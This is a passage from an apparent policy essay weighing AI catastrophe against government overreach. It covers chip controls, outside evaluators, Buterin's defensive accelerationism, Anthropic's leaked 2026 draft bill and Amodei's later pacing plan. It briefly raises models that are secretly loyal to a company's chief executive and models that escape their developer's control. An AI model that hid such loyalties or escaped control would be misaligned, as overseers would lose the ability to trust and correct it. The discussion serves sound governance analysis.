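| Limits on open-weight models | Keeps dangerous abilities from attackers for a time | Leave AI to a few companies that it can pressure |
| Liability | Makes carelessness expensive | Very little while courts are independent |
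| Whistleblower protection | Reveals dangers that companies hide | Almost nothing |
| Defensive technology | Limits the damage whoever attacks | Use some sensors to track people |

Advanced chips are the closest thing in AI to enriched uranium. Few companies can make them, and only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. A leading model needs tens of thousands of chips, in data centres that are hard to hide. Inspectors can count chips without reading anybody's messages, so monitoring large data centres is far less intrusive than monitoring citizens.

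Training keeps getting cheaper, as Narayanan and Kapoor warned, which weakens this approach. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell to a third each year, a model that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 120 in four years. A government would then have to watch thousands of ordinary businesses to keep such a model out of reach. Chip controls can delay access to such models with little loss of freedom, but not indefinitely.

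Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that we should not build artificial general intelligence and should engineer other kinds of AI instead. One way to enforce that choice would be a fixed cap on the computing power anyone may use for training. A cap gives officials little room for favouritism because the same limit applies to everyone. But it is crude, since it would stop a harmless large model and allow a dangerous small one.

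Outside testing can lower both risks. Evaluators who check whether a model would help someone make a pathogen could also check whether it is secretly loyal to the company's chief executive. These evaluators must be independent. Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies gave top marks to bad mortgage securities whose issuers paid the agencies' fees and could take their business elsewhere.

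Liability and whistleblower protection spread power instead of concentrating it, because any injured person can sue and any employee can report a danger. Liability is a weak deterrent against disasters that would cause more damage than a company could pay for. Whistleblowers can warn of a disaster, but only if they know what the company is doing. If AI systems do most of a company's research, fewer people will know enough to report anything. Whistleblower protection could then lose much of its value just as the danger grows, unless evaluators inside the company know enough to report dangers instead.

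Limits on open-weight models are the hardest of these to judge. A permanent ban would keep the best models with a few companies, while unrestricted release is irreversible. A fixed delay is a possible compromise. Defenders might get a model six months before everyone else, and the restriction would then expire without anyone having to give up power. A delay would help more against hacking than against biological attacks, because software companies can send out a fix overnight, but nobody can vaccinate the world in six months against a virus that doesn't exist yet.

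### Defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has the most developed programme for lowering both risks. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he proposed deliberately speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack. He calls the approach "d/acc", for defensive accelerationism, and says the "d" can also stand for decentralised or democratic.

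His examples include cleaner indoor air, faster vaccines, software that engineers can mathematically prove to be free of certain flaws, and tools that help the public judge claims without a central censor. Many of them work without anyone deciding who is dangerous. For example, an air filter removes a virus whether it came from a terrorist attack, a laboratory accident or an infected animal.

Imperfect defences can prevent a catastrophe. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others on average, cutting transmission by 70% through cleaner air and other measures lowers that number to 0.9, and the outbreak dies out. These measures work even if nobody identified the attacker beforehand, so the government needs less surveillance.

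The programme overlaps with Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for resilience over nonproliferation, but Buterin takes superintelligence more seriously. Filters and secure software might not stop a system much more capable than the people who designed them. Defences also cost money before anyone can see the benefit, and a building owner who cleans the air can't charge the neighbours for preventing an outbreak among them. Governments would probably have to pay for much of this, but many neglected pandemic preparation even after COVID-19.

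In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin considered what to do if defence weren't enough. He would start with liability, and if that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Large AI machines would contain a chip that let them run only if three international bodies all signed an approval each week. The same signatures would work for every machine, so nobody could authorise one data centre without authorising them all. Consumer laptops would be exempt.

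The proposal is a clever answer to selective abuse, because a president couldn't use the system to shut down a critic's company and spare a friend's. But any one of the three bodies could stop everything by refusing to sign, which would give it great bargaining power. A country that made its own chips could also leave the device out. Still, the proposal shows that a measure can be very strong without letting officials choose whom to punish.

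### The draft bill of October 2026

Most proposals for stopping a dangerous model would leave the decision to officials. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The argument that followed was largely about how easily the government should be able to stop a model.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic's draft bill let the government block a model's release or use only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The risk had to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and it had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

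Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the draft set no standards for the outside evaluators, who could certify themselves. AI companies could pay the evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, but they could still choose one with a reputation for leniency, much as issuers of mortgage securities chose among rating agencies.

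The rules for the court also favoured the developer. The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a block might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and "should be guarded against abuse", but shouldn't be so hard to use that the government never uses it. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and thinks the company put its business interests first. He accepts that officials might abuse the power, especially by threatening to use it, but wants the government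 to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it afterwards. Cimino had compared the draft to the rules for urgent dangers at work, but Mowshowitz observes that those rules let a court issue a temporary order without notifying the employer.

Anthropic had good reason to fear abuse, since the Pentagon had tried to cut it off from thousands of customers earlier that year. But the draft protected the company mainly by making the power slow and hard to use, which would also protect a reckless company with a dangerous model. Amodei himself had worried about slow institutions, which he compares in *Policy on the AI Exponential* to Treebeard, the tree-creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

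A time limit would be a better protection. An agency could block a model immediately on an evaluator's written finding, but the order would lapse after, say, 14 days unless a court extended it. A mistaken order would delay the company by two weeks, whereas a mistaken refusal to act could allow irreversible harm. The agency would have to publish its reasons and could not renew an order on the same evidence. Officials could still make private threats, but these would be less credible if a judge would soon see the evidence.

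The draft also weakened other checks. It would have overridden state laws on disclosure, independent evaluation and incident reporting. Hashim reports that it would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators or for what makes a model safe. If the federal government failed to act, whether because it was weak or because it was on good terms with the company, nobody else could have stepped in. Anthropic conceded that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

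### Amodei's November plan

About six weeks after the leak, Dario Amodei (2026) asked for a much stronger law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely. But he wants the law to require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, and to pace the most advanced models.

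Under the plan Parekh (2026) describes in *AI*, companies would assess a model when they started training it or using it internally, because an unreleased model can also go wrong or be stolen. Government agencies or government-licensed testers would then examine it. The government could block a training run as well as a release, through a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Companies that followed the rules could still be sued. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that Amodei wants federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so states could set stricter rules. The plan would fix several of the worst faults of the October draft.

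The plan would also give the government far more power. Parekh calls the combination "something close to a license to train", because an agency could stop a model without showing that disaster was imminent. A bad government could approve a loyal company's model and delay a critic's, or offer approval in return for a version without limits on surveillance. The plan does not require watching ordinary citizens, so it is far less intrusive than Bostrom's surveillance tags.

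Amodei's preferred method of pacing leaves even more room for favouritism. In September he suggested either limiting the computing power used for research or blocking models that became too capable for their safeguards. He now prefers blocking models, which rewards companies for making them safer. But someone has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough, and that judgement is easier to distort than a count of chips. The more discretion an agency has, the more it needs published criteria, judges who can review its decisions quickly and evaluators whom neither the company nor the president can dismiss.

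Other critics think the plan would do too little about catastrophe. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Amodei is offering to slow from 90 km/h to 85 when the driver needs to stop. He mainly criticizes Anthropic's voluntary promise to wait 14 days after training a leading model before using it to improve later ones.

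Häggström imagines six more generations of Claude before AI becomes extremely capable. Six waits of 14 days would add up to only 12 weeks, but six of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would add up to 12 to 18 months. That could be enough time to find and repair some serious faults, though it wouldn't help if nobody knew how to repair them. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei considers very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a few weeks matter that much, companies are unlikely to wait much longer without a law that binds their rivals too.

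David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, objected that the plan was "regulatory capture". In a post quoted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), he argued that big companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but that the rules don't work for the many small custom models that businesses use. The arithmetic supports his point about fixed costs. A $10 million audit would take 0.02% of revenue at a company that earns $50 billion, but 20% at one that earns $50 million.

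Lawmakers could answer much of this objection by exempting developers whose models are far from the frontier. A start-up that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford the audit. But VandeHei and Allen point out that small models can be risky too, especially if people can download and modify them. An exemption would therefore protect competition but leave some danger, which defensive technology would have to address.

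Rules can favour a company by being too weak as well as too strict. Sacks fears strict rules that keep competitors out, but Hashim complained that the October draft left Anthropic's own models hard to block. The draft is better evidence of capture than the November plan, which would let a government agency stop Anthropic's training runs. Letting a regulated company write the law is unwise in either case. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, which is why he doesn't want the industry to regulate itself. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also wants regulation but would not leave it to Anthropic and OpenAI.

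OpenAI's alternative would give the government less power. On the day Amodei published his plan, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, which companies would raise only after proving their safeguards. Parekh notes that they named no enforcer and no waiting period. Leaving out an enforcer avoids creating a power that a tyrant could abuse, but it means a reckless company can ignore the limits. By early December, Congress had passed no new law on any of this.

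### When no safe course would exist

A middle course between catastrophe and dystopia would be incoherent if every combination of measures strong enough to stop catastrophe were dangerous in the hands of a bad government. Measures that are too weak to stop catastrophe alone may be enough together. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% and five independent measures each cut it by 30%. Together they would reduce it to 0.20 × 0.7⁵, or about 3.4%. If each measure also gave a tyrant a little help, adding half a percentage point to the chance of dystopia, the total risk would be about 5.9%.

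In practice, measures aren't independent, because a government that stopped enforcing its laws would disable testing, chip controls and the power to block training all at once. A good set of measures therefore includes some that work without the government's cooperation, such as secure software and clean air, and some that other authorities can enforce, such as state laws.

Countries also need a way to restrain one another. Rivals can inspect each other without creating a world government, so this restraint need not lead to the world tyranny Thiel fears. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites, and neither gained authority over the other's citizens. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its controls on chip exports, and he welcomes a new hotline through which the two countries can report AI incidents.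 A hotline provides much less restraint than mutual inspection of data centres would, and Chinese leaders may see little reason to accept inspections from a country that denies them chips.

Conditions today are still fairly good for preventing catastrophe without oppressive control. The most capable models need scarce chips and large buildings, and many people who want synthetic DNA have to order it from a company, so authorities can guard these few points without watching everyone. But cheaper training and benchtop DNA machines are eroding that advantage, and prevention without oppressive control will remain possible only if defences improve before the advantage disappears. If someone could train a dangerous model on a home computer and make a pandemic virus in a kitchen, and no vaccine or filter could keep up, only surveillance of every home could prevent an attack. Legal limits on that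 surveillance, such as court orders and expiry dates, would not make it safe under a bad government.
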